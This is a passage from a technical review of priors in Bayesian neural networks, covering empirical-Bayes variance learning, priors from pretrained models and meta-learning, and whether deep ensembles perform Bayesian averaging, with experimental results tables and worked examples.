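Here vᵢ is the posterior variance in direction i. The difference v − vᵢ is almost v in directions that the data determine well, and almost zero in directions that the data barely constrain. The condition therefore means that v equals ‖θ̂‖² divided by the effective number of weights that the data determine. In the one-weight example, that number is 0.97 at the solution. If we start from v = 1 and recompute θ̂ each time, v becomes 7.2, then 8.70, then 8.75.

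The ELBO update gave the same answer, and the two conditions are algebraically equivalent whenever the approximate posterior has the exact means and variances. The methods give different variances for real networks because they approximate the posterior in different ways.

Immer, Bauer and colleagues made the Laplace estimate practical for larger networks in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021). In outline, the procedure is:

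1. Train the network for a while with weight decay set by the current v.
2. Estimate the curvature at the current weights. A cheap version looks at each weight separately and sums the squared gradients of the individual examples' log-probabilities.
3. Insert the curvature into the formula and move v by a gradient step that raises the estimate.
4. Return to step 1 with the new v.

Harvey and colleagues tested this low-compute version with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it further on smaller tasks: ten classes of object (CIFAR-10), 102 kinds of flower and 37 breeds of pet. The baseline was a single network with one weight-decay strength, chosen by grid search on held-out data, which amounts to a fixed isotropic Gaussian prior with a tuned variance. The learned priors were also zero-mean Gaussians, with one variance for the pretrained layers and another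 for the new output layer. The last column uses a reweighted ELBO that Harvey and colleagues propose. Entries are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three training sets.

| Task (training images) | Tuned fixed variance | Learned, Laplace | Learned, reweighted ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (100) | 67.7 | 67.5 | 62.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | 87.7 | 88.2 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (10,000) | 94.6 | 95.1 | 91.3 |
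| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 97.0 | 96.9 | 92.9 |
| Flowers (510) | 86.4 | 85.3 | 81.6 |
| Flowers (1,020) | 92.8 | 92.5 | 90.0 |
| Pets (370) | 87.6 | 88.2 | 83.2 |
| Pets (3,441) | 93.1 | 93.2 | 91.8 |

The Laplace method scored within about a point of the tuned variance, better on four tasks and worse on four. The reweighted ELBO scored worse on all eight, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. These comparisons show how well each method sets the strength of weight decay. They provide little evidence about Bayesian averaging, because the baseline does none, and Harvey and colleagues found that their own method gave similar accuracy with or without it.

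The Laplace estimate failed when Harvey and colleagues centred the prior on the pretrained weights instead of on zero. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 35.0%, against 69.0% for a grid search with the same kind of prior. With 510 flower images, it was 22.9% against 86.1%. One possible cause is a feedback loop in which a narrow prior keeps the weights close to its centre, and that short distance makes the next estimate of v smaller, which narrows the prior further. The one-weight prior shrinks to zero in the same way when the average is 0.3.

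### Does learning the variance always help?

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) write in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that learning the variance of a Gaussian prior "always results in clear empirical improvements" over a fixed isotropic one. They say this of several of the Bayesian methods they cite, but don't specify which ones or how large the improvements are.

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), in which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues introduced Bayes by Backprop, reports the opposite. They tried to learn the prior's parameters from gradients of the ELBO and, as Harvey and colleagues quote them, found this "to not be useful, and yield worse results". Blundell and colleagues published no comparison, so it is not known how much worse the results were.

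The gains in Wu and colleagues' paper, which is also on the list, are small and inconsistent. The results on pretrained networks don't support the claim any better. Learning the variance does not always improve on a carefully tuned one, and the improvement is rarely clear.

The claim that learning the variance improves results is more plausible when the comparison is with a fixed variance that nobody has tuned. Wu and colleagues found that test scores depended strongly on the value at which the variance was fixed. Much of the gain from Tran and colleagues' hierarchical prior also came from using the data to help set each layer's scale.

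The largest practical gain from learning the variance is in computing time. With the prior centred on the pretrained weights, Harvey and colleagues ran a grid search over 36 pairs of variances at four learning rates, which took 144 training runs and 88.5 hours. The Laplace method took four runs and 4.7 hours, and the reweighted ELBO took 2.2 hours.

Learned variances have not settled the question of temperature either. The results in *The fine print on tempered posteriors* were mixed even when the marginal likelihood set the variances. A single learned variance is also very unlikely to have removed the cold-posterior effect in the ResNet of Wenzel and colleagues, because they tried a range of variances by hand and none removed it.

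### Is the marginal likelihood measuring the right thing?

The variance that makes the training data most probable may not give the best predictions. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues argued this in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022). We can see why by revealing the data one example at a time. The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model gives each label after updating on the earlier ones, so its negative logarithm is a sum of NLLs. The table shows that sum for the one-weight example when all four observations equal 3.

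| Prior variance | First observation | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.52 | 1.87 | 1.44 | 1.26 | 8.08 |
| 8.75 | 2.52 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 5.97 |
| 100 | 3.27 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.06 | 6.72 |

The variances 8.75 and 100 predict equally well, to two decimal places, from the second observation on. The marginal likelihood is higher for 8.75 because of the first column, where the model predicts before seeing any data, and that prediction has no practical use. A variance of 1 predicts worse than either in every column, so its lower marginal likelihood does reflect worse later predictions.

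Lotfi and colleagues proposed the *conditional* marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early terms and scores only the predictions made after the model has seen part of the data. In the example, dropping the first column makes 8.75 and 100 practically tied. This criterion resembles a validation score, since the model learns from some examples and is scored on others. Harvey and colleagues found that a Laplace version of it performed about as well as grid search on held-out data. That version still needed a separate training run for each candidate variance, so it lost the main practical advantage of empirical Bayes.

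The objection matters less when the marginal likelihood is used only to set one variance per layer. The error in the example is harmless because the two variances give nearly the same posterior. The objection is more serious when the marginal likelihood is used to choose between quite different priors or architectures, because the loss on those first forecasts can outweigh real differences in later ones.

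### Variances that shrink because the posterior is crude

The gap between the ELBO and the log marginal likelihood changes with the prior variance v, so the variance that maximises the ELBO can be far from the one that maximises the marginal likelihood.

The earlier example of mean-field variational inference (MFVI), with P weights and 50 identical inputs of squared length 2, makes the shift easy to calculate if the labels average 3. The exact marginal likelihood is highest at v = 4.49 for every P. The penalty on wide priors in the exact formula is ½ log(1 + 100v), but in the ELBO it is ½ P log(1 + 100v/P). With 1,024 weights at v = 4.49, the exact penalty is about 3 and the ELBO's is about 186. Maximising the ELBO therefore gives a much narrower prior:

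| Method | Learned variance v | Mean prediction | Variance of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, any number of weights | 4.49 | 2.99 | 0.020 |
| MFVI, 2 weights | 2.25 | 2.99 | 0.040 |
| MFVI, 10 weights | 0.52 | 2.94 | 0.17 |
| MFVI, 100 weights | 0.22 | 2.87 | 0.37 |
| MFVI, 1,024 weights | 0.20 | 2.86 | 0.40 |

The data and the right answer are the same in every row. The learned variance falls because a narrower prior reduces the error MFVI makes by ignoring correlations, though with 1,024 weights the prediction is still 20 times too uncertain. The learned value of 0.20 mostly reflects the approximation rather than the problem.

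Harvey and colleagues prove a similar result for an even simpler approximate posterior, a Gaussian with one variance shared by all the weights. They study a linear model with D random features, N training points and a prior variance of 1. As D grows with N fixed, the best posterior variance under the ELBO approaches the prior variance. In their test problem, a sine wave with 20 training points, 1,024 features and noise variance 0.01, their formula gives a posterior variance of 0.34 if the signal's scale is 1 and the noise variance is set to its true value. The predictions then have a standard deviation of about 0.58 at the training points, compared with 0.1 for the noise.

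The same fault appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with the prior variances learned at the same time. Maximising the ELBO gave a test accuracy of 28.6%. During training, the approximate posterior moved towards the prior while the fit to the labels did not visibly improve.

They remedy this by multiplying the log-likelihood term by D/N, the reweighting in the accuracy table above. The ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 87.3%. In the linear model, the posterior variance falls from 0.34 to 0.0099 and no longer approaches the prior's as D grows.

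This is a tempered likelihood with T = N/D, which is below 0.001 for a network with more than a million weights and 1,000 images. In this setting, learning the variance through the ELBO worked only with a very cold likelihood, and it did not make Bayes' rule work better at T = 1. The correction also made the linear model's error bars too narrow far from the training data, and Harvey and colleagues say that the choice of D/N needs more theoretical support.

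### Variances that grow because most directions are flat

Edeling and Coveney had the opposite problem with the Laplace estimate, which became excessively large when they chose one variance for all the weights of a trained network. This happened because the left side of their condition, ‖θ̂‖², sums the squares of all the weights, while a flat direction adds almost nothing to the right side.

Suppose a network has a million weights with a typical squared size of 0.01, so that ‖θ̂‖² is 10,000, and the data determine only 100 directions. The learned prior variance v must then be about 10,000/100 = 100, which is 10,000 times the typical squared weight. A posterior with that variance in the 999,900 directions the data don't determine would produce wild predictions.

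Part of the trouble is that the Laplace formula requires θ̂ to be the most probable weights under the same prior, and this assumption is broken here. If it held, a weight that did not affect the loss would be zero, because only the prior would act on it, and it would add nothing to ‖θ̂‖². Edeling and Coveney start from networks already trained, usually without matching weight decay, so the weights keep whatever values they had along flat directions of the loss.

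Their remedy is to estimate v only in the directions that matter:

1. Find the d directions in which the average training loss curves most sharply. Their algorithm needs only products of the curvature matrix with vectors, so it never has to store the matrix.
2. Project the trained weights onto these directions and compute the squared length of the projection.
3. Solve the same condition for v, with this squared length on the left and only the d directions on the right. It always has exactly one solution.
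4. Sample weights that vary in these d directions and stay at their trained values in all others.
5. Increase d, repeating the steps, until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of a held-out set of labels.

In the invented network, if the 100 directions have the same typical squared weight as the rest, the projection has a squared length of 1 and v drops from 100 to about 0.01. Step 5 needs held-out data, so the method loses one advantage of empirical Bayes. Edeling and Coveney do not give a value for the inflated variance or compare their learned value with a tuned one, so it is unclear how much the prior contributes to their results.

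The experiments compare two weights for the likelihood. One is the standard Bayesian weight, and the other averages the loss over the N training examples instead of summing it, which amounts to a tempered likelihood with T = N. On a toy curve with 50 training points, the averaged loss needed two directions to reach the target coverage, while the standard weight needed 31. With 1,000 points, the standard weight needed 43 and its mean prediction was visibly worse.

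The same comparison on the concrete dataset used a network of about a million weights and 927 training examples. The averaged loss needed three directions. With the standard weight, the 90% intervals covered only about 60% of the held-out labels, even with 50 directions.

A much warmer likelihood hurt a model that generates molecules as strings of characters. With the network's weights fixed, 8,692 of 10,000 generated strings were valid molecules. When the weights varied along three directions, 8,732 were valid under the standard likelihood weight and 4,435 under the averaged loss.

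Harvey and colleagues needed a temperature far below 1 to make a learned variance useful, while Edeling and Coveney's regression networks did best at a temperature far above 1. This difference is consistent with how they approximate the posterior. Harvey and colleagues use a Gaussian with one shared variance, which ignores correlations between weights, as MFVI does. Its predictions are therefore too uncertain, and lowering the temperature helps. Edeling and Coveney confine the posterior to a few directions, which makes predictions too certain, as with the low-rank approximations that Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes studied, so raising the temperature helps.

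## Can a prior taken from other data or a trained model do better?

When only the variance of a prior comes from the training set, the prior is still centred on zero. Data from a related task can also supply weights that already work and the directions in which they can change without hurting performance. Priors built from such data can cut errors substantially when the new task has few labelled examples. Their effect on calibration is less clear, because several of the main studies did not measure it.

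### Reusing a posterior as a prior

Bayes' rule lets us process data in stages. The posterior from the first batch becomes the prior for the second, and the result is the same as if all the data had arrived together.

In the one-weight example, suppose an earlier task supplied 100 observations at x = 1 with an average of 2.5. Starting from a very wide prior, the posterior for the slope has mean 2.5 and variance 0.01. If the new task has the same slope, this posterior is the right prior for our four observations, which average 3. If the slopes may differ, it is too narrow. A simple remedy is to multiply its variance by a factor λ:

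| λ | Prior variance | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 2.52 | 0.0096 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.64 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.90 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.00 | 0.249 |

If the two slopes differ by a random amount with variance d, the correct prior variance is 0.01 + d. So if they typically differ by about 1, λ should be about 100.

This procedure is legitimate because it counts each label once. If we instead centred the prior on 3, the average of our own four observations, and gave it a variance of 0.01, the posterior would have a standard deviation of 0.1, when four observations justify one no smaller than 0.5. *Pre-Train Your Loss* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats learning a prior as principled as long as it does not use exactly the same labelled data as the likelihood. Reusing the training inputs without their labels is also safe, because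 the likelihood describes only the labels given the inputs.

### A prior from a pretrained network

In ordinary transfer learning, engineers start from a network trained on a large dataset and continue training it on a smaller one. The pretrained weights are only a starting point, and nothing in the loss refers to them afterwards. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues put the information into the prior, which changes the loss itself:

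1. Take a pretrained network and continue its original training for the equivalent of about 30 passes through the data, saving the weights at intervals.
2. Use the average of the saved weights as the prior's mean. Build the covariance from two equal parts: the variance of each weight on its own, and a low-rank matrix that records how the weights moved together. This recipe is called SWAG.
3. Discard the old output layer and multiply the covariance by λ, choosing the value that works best on held-out images from the new task.
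4. Give the new output layer a zero-mean isotropic Gaussian prior, and draw ten networks from the posterior with SG-MCMC.

The same prior also works without averaging over networks. Searching for the single most probable network under it takes about as much compute as ordinary transfer learning.

Most of the experiments used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR, which trains a network without labels to recognise when two altered copies come from the same image. The table gives test errors in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Standard" means ordinary transfer learning with weight decay, and the ensemble has as many networks as the Bayesian model average.

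| New task (training images) | Standard, one network | Standard, ensemble | Learned prior, one network | Zero-mean prior, Bayesian average | Learned prior, Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (100) | 61.0 | 57.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 | 43.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | 36.8 | 32.3 | 26.8 | 44.9 | 21.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (10,000) | 10.9 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
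| CIFAR-100 (50,000) | 17.9 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| Flowers (1,000) | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| Pets (3,000) | 18.9 | 18.1 | 18.2 | 25.2 | 17.1 |

With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the learned prior cut the error of a single network by 10 points, and Bayesian averaging cut it by another 5.2 points. With the zero-mean prior, the Bayesian average was 8 points worse than a single network from standard transfer learning. Averaging therefore helped much more when the prior was informative. With all 50,000 images, the total gain was 0.4 points.

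An ensemble without the learned prior beat a single network by 4.5 points at 1,000 images, nearly as much as Bayesian averaging gained with the learned prior. The comparison does not include an ensemble trained under the learned prior, so it is unclear whether posterior sampling adds anything that a plain ensemble would not.

The zero-mean column is also hard to interpret. The paper describes these Bayesian networks as trained from scratch, but an error of 10.9% on about 1,000 flower photographs is surprisingly low for a network without pretraining. If the networks started from pretrained weights, the column shows the effect of the prior alone. Otherwise it also includes the effect of not starting from pretrained weights.

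### Which part of the learned prior matters?

The learned prior's covariance appears to matter more than its mean. When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues kept the learned mean but replaced the covariance with a tuned isotropic one, the error on CIFAR-100 was consistently higher. A diagonal covariance was also much worse than one with a low-rank part, though a fairly low rank was enough.

To find out why, they moved the pretrained weights along the five main directions of the covariance and measured the test loss on CIFAR-10. The loss rose far less than it did along random directions. The prior therefore lets the weights move freely in directions that have little effect on the new task's loss and restricts them in other directions.

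In Harvey and colleagues' grid searches with isotropic priors, moving the prior mean from zero to the pretrained weights also made little difference, changing accuracy by at most 1.3 points on two small training sets. A network that starts training from the pretrained weights already has most of the information that this prior mean would add.

Rescaling was also essential. Setting λ too small did much more damage than setting it too large. Similarly, in the one-weight example, the unscaled prior held the estimate at 2.52 with very little uncertainty.

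### Accuracy, likelihood and temperature

The methods rank differently on uncertainty than on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian average with the learned prior had the best NLL, and the one with the zero-mean prior came second, although it often had the worst accuracy. Averaging thus seems to have improved NLL at least as much as the learned prior did, while the prior accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

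The learned prior with averaging also looked better calibrated in plots of confidence against accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper gives no ECE values for these plots and does not compare against a single network with a simple recalibration step, which might close part of the gap.

The advantage also held on slightly different test images. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of 2,000 newly collected photographs chosen to resemble CIFAR-10. After training on all 50,000 training images, the Bayesian average with the learned prior had an error of 8.8% on this set, compared with 9.8% for a single network with the same prior and 10.3% for standard transfer learning.

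These results provide little evidence about whether a learned prior makes Bayes' rule work at T = 1. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, and chose the sampler's temperature from eight values between 1 and 10⁻⁸. In further experiments, where the network labels every pixel of a photograph, they fixed the temperature at 2 × 10⁻⁸. The gains there were small. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs for this task, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 73.2% to 74.2%.

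### Priors centred on large language models

Recent work on language models centres a prior on pretrained weights in a simpler way. Training all the weights of a large model takes a lot of compute, so practitioners often use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). This freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and learns an update BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an update of rank 8, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 16.8 million to 65,536.

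A zero-mean Gaussian prior on A and B therefore centres the prior for the full matrix, W₀ + BA, on the pretrained weights. If every entry of A and B has variance v, each entry of BA has variance 8v², so halving v cuts that variance to a quarter.

*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) estimates the precision of this prior before fine-tuning and uses it as weight decay during training. Calibration improved, but accuracy fell on the smallest training sets, where the prior kept the model close to its pretrained state. From about 1,000 examples on, accuracy changed little. In the image experiments, by contrast, a learned prior raised accuracy on small datasets. The difference may arise because an isotropic prior on A and B restricts the model equally in all directions, including those the new task needs.

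The paper also tested the Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood for choosing the precision. The estimate gave precisions orders of magnitude too low after fine-tuning without a prior. After fine-tuning under the prior, it gave nearly the same precision as the new method and matched its NLL and calibration. The same mismatch between the trained weights and the prior inflated the variance in Edeling and Coveney's networks.

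Other methods replace the single update with a distribution over updates. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) averages predictions over a posterior on low-rank updates to frozen weights. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) derives its distribution from a Gaussian process approximation that has ordinary LoRA as a limiting case, and tests the method on models with up to 30 billion weights. It criticises BLoB, an earlier method, for treating all the adapter weights as independent, the assumption that causes trouble for MFVI in other settings.

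### A prior centred on the same training labels

MOPED, the method in *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo, 2019), first trains an ordinary network on the same task to fit the labels as well as possible. It then gives each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1 centred on its trained value, and runs MFVI. The approximate posterior also starts at the trained weights, with a standard deviation proportional to the size of each weight.

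The table gives validation accuracy in per cent. In the middle column, MFVI started from random values.

| Data and network | Ordinary network | MFVI | MOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips, ResNet-101 | 85.1 | 2.9 | 86.7 |
| City sounds, VGGish | 81.7 | 14.3 | 81.9 |
| Retina scans, VGG | 84.2 | 84.3 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| FashionMNIST, small convolutional | 92.1 | 90.6 | 92.3 |

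MFVI had barely learned anything on the two largest networks, but with MOPED it matched or slightly beat the ordinary network in every case. The improvement may not be due to the prior, because MOPED also changed the starting point for training.

With 50,000 images, a Gaussian prior with variance 1 corresponds to a weight decay of 1/50,000, about a hundred times weaker than the decay that Wenzel and colleagues tuned for their ordinary network. Moving the centre of such a weak prior from zero to the trained weights should make little difference, so most of the improvement probably came from starting at the trained weights. A run with that starting point and a zero-mean prior would settle the question, but Krishnan and colleagues do not report one on these networks.

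The weak prior also limits the harm from using the labels twice. In the one-weight example, MOPED would centre the prior on 3, and the posterior variance would be 0.2 instead of the 0.25 that the data alone justify, the same reduction as one extra observation would give. A narrower prior would make the posterior much more overconfident. As the previous section showed, choosing both the prior mean and variance by maximising the marginal likelihood would shrink the prior variance to zero.

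The best evidence on uncertainty comes from the retina scans, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. The test is a form of selective prediction, with a doctor taking the scans on which the model abstains:

| Method | Accuracy on all scans | Accuracy on the most certain half |
|---|---|---|
| MOPED | 85.7 | 93.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 |
| MFVI | 84.3 | 88.1 |
| Ordinary network | 84.2 | 86.1 |

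MOPED's lead over the deep ensemble grew from 1.1 points to 3.8 when the models could abstain, so MOPED was better at identifying its own likely mistakes. Krishnan and colleagues took the other methods' figures from the published benchmark rather than rerunning them. The test measures only how well a model ranks its predictions by uncertainty. They report no NLL or ECE, so it is unknown whether predictions made with 90% confidence were correct 90% of the time.

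### Learning a prior from many datasets

With several related datasets, one can learn both the mean and the variance of a prior without the collapse. Suppose three tasks like our one-weight example have averages of 2, 3 and 4, each with an error variance of 0.25. The prior that makes these averages most probable has mean 3 and variance 0.42, which is the variance of the averages (0.67) minus the part due to noise (0.25). The prior's variance describes how much real tasks differ. Two tasks with averages of 2.8 and 3.2 would still give a prior variance of zero, so the method needs enough datasets.

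This approach is called *meta-learning*. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, apply it to whole networks. The prior is a Gaussian for the incoming weights of each unit, with a learned mean and learned correlations. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a few datasets and split each into a context set, whose labels the model sees, and a target set, which it must predict.
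2. Feed each context example to small auxiliary networks, one per layer. Each outputs an invented target for that layer's units and a noise level that says how much weight the target deserves. The last layer uses the real labels.
3. Compute the posterior for the first layer's weights. With Gaussian priors and these invented targets, this is Bayesian linear regression and has an exact formula.
4. Sample the first layer's weights, pass the inputs through, and repeat for each later layer.
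5. Score the sampled networks by the log probability of the target labels plus the ELBO on the context set. Adjust the prior and the auxiliary networks to raise the score.

The ELBO alone, which amounts to empirical Bayes across datasets, was harder to optimise and sometimes stayed stuck near the standard prior.

Functions drawn from priors trained on 100,000 artificial datasets looked almost the same as the sawtooth waves and step functions used to generate the data. Gaussian priors on weights can therefore express quite complicated beliefs about functions once they have the right means and correlations.

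The main experiment compared the learned prior with a standard zero-mean Gaussian whose variance shrinks with layer width. It covered three artificial problems and one real one. The real problem was to predict rainfall around Switzerland from location and temperature, with no observations inside Switzerland. The learned prior for this problem came from about 7,300 past weather maps. Rainfall patterns drawn from it were patchy and non-negative, while the standard prior produced negative rainfall.

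On 16 test datasets per problem, the learned prior improved both the average error and the log probability of the test values in almost every case, under six inference methods that included MFVI and HMC. For the rainfall data, a small-batch sampler replaced HMC. The log probability is NLL with the sign reversed, so it measures the quality of the whole forecast, not only its central value. Rochussen and Fortuin did not measure calibration separately. They also did not tune the standard prior's variance, which probably exaggerates the learned prior's advantage.

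Cheng and colleagues found that swapping one simple zero-centred prior for another hardly mattered under approximate inference. By contrast, the learned prior, which had informative means and correlations, did help, even under MFVI. But the inference methods still differed considerably under this prior. On the artificial problems, the learned prior was close to correct by construction, so the differences there must come mostly from the approximations.

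When few datasets are available, Rochussen and Fortuin proposed learning only part of the prior, starting with the earliest layers, and leaving the rest at the standard setting. In one test, the task was to predict the age of infant abalone (a shellfish) after learning from two datasets, one of males and one of females. Learning 80% of the prior worked best, and learning all of it clearly overfitted. With ten groups of mouse bone-marrow cells, 50% worked best. They compared these fractions on the test task itself, so a practitioner would need another dataset to choose one. They consider finding a good prior an unsolved problem when only one dataset is available.

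### Priors from rules

A prior can also encode knowledge that no dataset of labels contains. *Bayesian Neural Networks with Domain Knowledge Priors* (Sam, Pukdee et al., 2024) expresses this knowledge as a penalty φ that measures how badly a network breaks a rule on a given input. For a double pendulum with friction, φ is how much the predicted energy exceeds the current energy. For images with misleading backgrounds, φ measures how strongly the output responds to background pixels.

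They then act as if they had observed φ = 0 on a set of unlabelled inputs, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ. Starting from an isotropic Gaussian prior, they use variational inference to fit a Gaussian with a low-rank covariance to the resulting posterior. The fitted Gaussian becomes the prior for the labelled data, and no label is counted twice because the first stage uses none. A small τ enforces the rule strictly, while a very large τ recovers the isotropic prior.

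The main image test used DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a background patch whose link to the digit differs between training and testing. The learned prior raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2% and cut the background penalty from 1.06 to 0.44. On the pendulum, it cut violations of the energy rule from 0.032 to 0.0025, but prediction error rose slightly, from 0.0036 to 0.0041. On hospital records with a clinical rule, the two priors performed almost equally.

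These networks were small, with eight hidden units for the digits. Sam and colleagues also tuned the weight of the prior, trying values between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻⁶. If the loss is an average over the training examples, Bayes' theorem would set this weight to about 0.0005 for the 2,000 hospital records, so the prior had far less influence than the theorem prescribes. They did not report NLL or calibration, so the gains are in accuracy and in how well the networks obeyed the rule.

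A simpler method did better on the digits. Adding φ directly to the training loss of an ordinary network gave 79.0% accuracy, and an ensemble of such networks reached 81.8%, with a background penalty of 0.14. The ensemble computes φ while training every member, whereas the Bayesian method computes it once, when it builds the prior. That saving matters if φ takes a lot of compute or if the average needs many networks, but here the Bayesian method averaged only three.

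## Are deep ensembles a Bayesian average under a learned prior?

Deep ensembles are much simpler than the learned priors of the previous section, yet they often give better uncertainty estimates than Bayesian neural networks. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that this is because an ensemble is a Bayesian average under a prior learned implicitly from the data during training. Their proof is correct for an idealised ensemble, but it applies equally to a single network, so it can't explain why averaging several of them helps.

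### How large is the advantage?

In the best-known comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained networks on image, text and advertising data and tested them on inputs increasingly different from the training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they distorted the test images in the same ways as the HMC study did. The competing methods included variational inference and *dropout*, which switches off random units at prediction time and averages the results.

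An ensemble of ten networks had the highest accuracy on the distorted images and the lowest calibration error when the distortion was strong. A single network recalibrated on held-out data was well calibrated on clean images, but its calibration error rose sharply with distortion. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not help with medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from having more weights. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the gain. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI) did best on one task, classifying MNIST digits that had been rotated or shifted sideways, although it was the least accurate method on the unaltered digits.

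In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) tested more realistic shifts, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. With convolutional networks, ensembles were generally more accurate and better calibrated than methods that approximate a single peak of the posterior, often by a wide margin. This held even when all members started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the starting weights of their last layers. On the wildlife photographs, though, dropout and SWAG (the Gaussian method from the previous section) were about as accurate as a plain ensemble.

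Ensembles gave no benefit on two text tasks where training started from a pretrained transformer, and MFVI was the most accurate method there. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members started so close together that they all ended at the same peak of the posterior.

They also compared each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 with the HMC samples of Izmailov and colleagues. Dropout, SWAG and IVON, which each describe a single peak, all came closer to HMC than the deep ensemble. The advantage of ensembles therefore probably doesn't come from approximating the posterior under a Gaussian prior more closely. The evidence is imperfect because the HMC chains only partly agreed with one another.

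The 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues also tests active learning, where ensembles clearly beat a single network on CIFAR-10. But an ensemble trained on randomly chosen images matched a single network that selected its own, so most of the gain came from better predictions and little from selecting better images.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks that train on many datasets and can then predict on a new table of data without further training. Ensembles improved the average log probability of the test labels by 1.7% to 3.1%. SG-MCMC and IVON, which explore the neighbourhood of each solution, improved it less. With 1,000 rows of data, an ensemble did about as well as one network of the next larger size.

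There are several exceptions to the pattern:

- *Graphs.* For networks that process graphs, such as road maps or molecules, *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles gave the test labels less than 1% more probability than a single network in classification, and about 5% more in regression. The usual figure for images is about 20%.
- *Aircraft engines.* Basora, Viens and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics*, predicted how long engines would last before failing. No method was best in every situation.
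- *Accurate sampling.* Kobialka and colleagues found that posterior sampling outperformed cheaper methods, including ensembles of ten, on small regression tasks and on images. HMC also beat ensembles on clean CIFAR-10 images.

So the fact to explain is narrower than "ensembles beat Bayesian networks". Ensembles usually beat cheap approximations to the posterior, especially in convolutional networks.

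### A prior that equals its own posterior

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues start their argument from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result. If the likelihood has the same value everywhere the prior puts any probability, the rescaling cancels it and the posterior equals the prior.

The earlier example with two weights, in which every training input is (1, 1), shows how this can happen. The likelihood depends only on θ₁ + θ₂, and if the labels average 3, it is highest when the sum is 3. If the prior gives probability 1/3 to each of the settings (3, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 3), the posterior does too, because all three fit the data equally well. They all predict 3 at the input (1, 1), but at (1, −1) they predict 3, 0 and −3. The average over them therefore expresses uncertainty about the unfamiliar input.

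The main result concerns the ELBO when we choose both the prior π and the approximate posterior q to maximise it. It needs three assumptions:

1. The likelihood reaches a maximum, and that maximum is above zero. Many weight settings may share it.
2. The prior can be any distribution over the weights.
3. The family of approximate posteriors contains the true posterior for any prior that maximises the marginal likelihood.

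The prior appears only in the ELBO's second term, the divergence between q and π. That term is zero when the two are equal and reduces the ELBO otherwise, so the best prior is a copy of q. With this prior, the ELBO equals the average log-likelihood under q, which is highest when q puts all its probability on maximum-likelihood weights. The likelihood is constant on those weights, so the posterior equals the prior, and q is therefore the exact posterior.

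It follows that q and π maximise the ELBO if and only if they are equal and put all their probability on maximum-likelihood weights. If each of an ensemble's M members has such weights, the distribution that gives each member probability 1/M (a mixture of point masses) is an optimal prior and also its own posterior. Averaging over it is exact and takes M predictions. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues conclude that ensembles are the only Bayesian neural networks that average over their posterior exactly.

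They also note that ordinary Bayesian networks use a fixed Gaussian prior or learn at most its variance, while an ensemble implicitly learns the whole prior distribution and tends to do better. When learning a prior, they write, "it is likely better to be overly flexible rather than overly restrictive".

### How exact must the ties be?

The members of a real ensemble do not fit the training data equally well, and small differences in fit can change the posterior a lot. Suppose two networks trained on 50,000 images differ in total log-likelihood by 3, or 0.00006 per image. With equal prior probability, the better one gets 95% of the posterior and the other 5%, but the ensemble weights them equally. An ordinary ensemble is therefore not the posterior under a prior that puts equal point masses on its members.

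Most practitioners also use weight decay, so they do not train the ensemble members to maximize likelihood alone. A classifier that gets every training label right can usually keep raising its likelihood by scaling up its weights, so no maximum exists unless something limits their size. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that clipping the weights would provide a limit, but engineers normally stop training long before the weights reach it.

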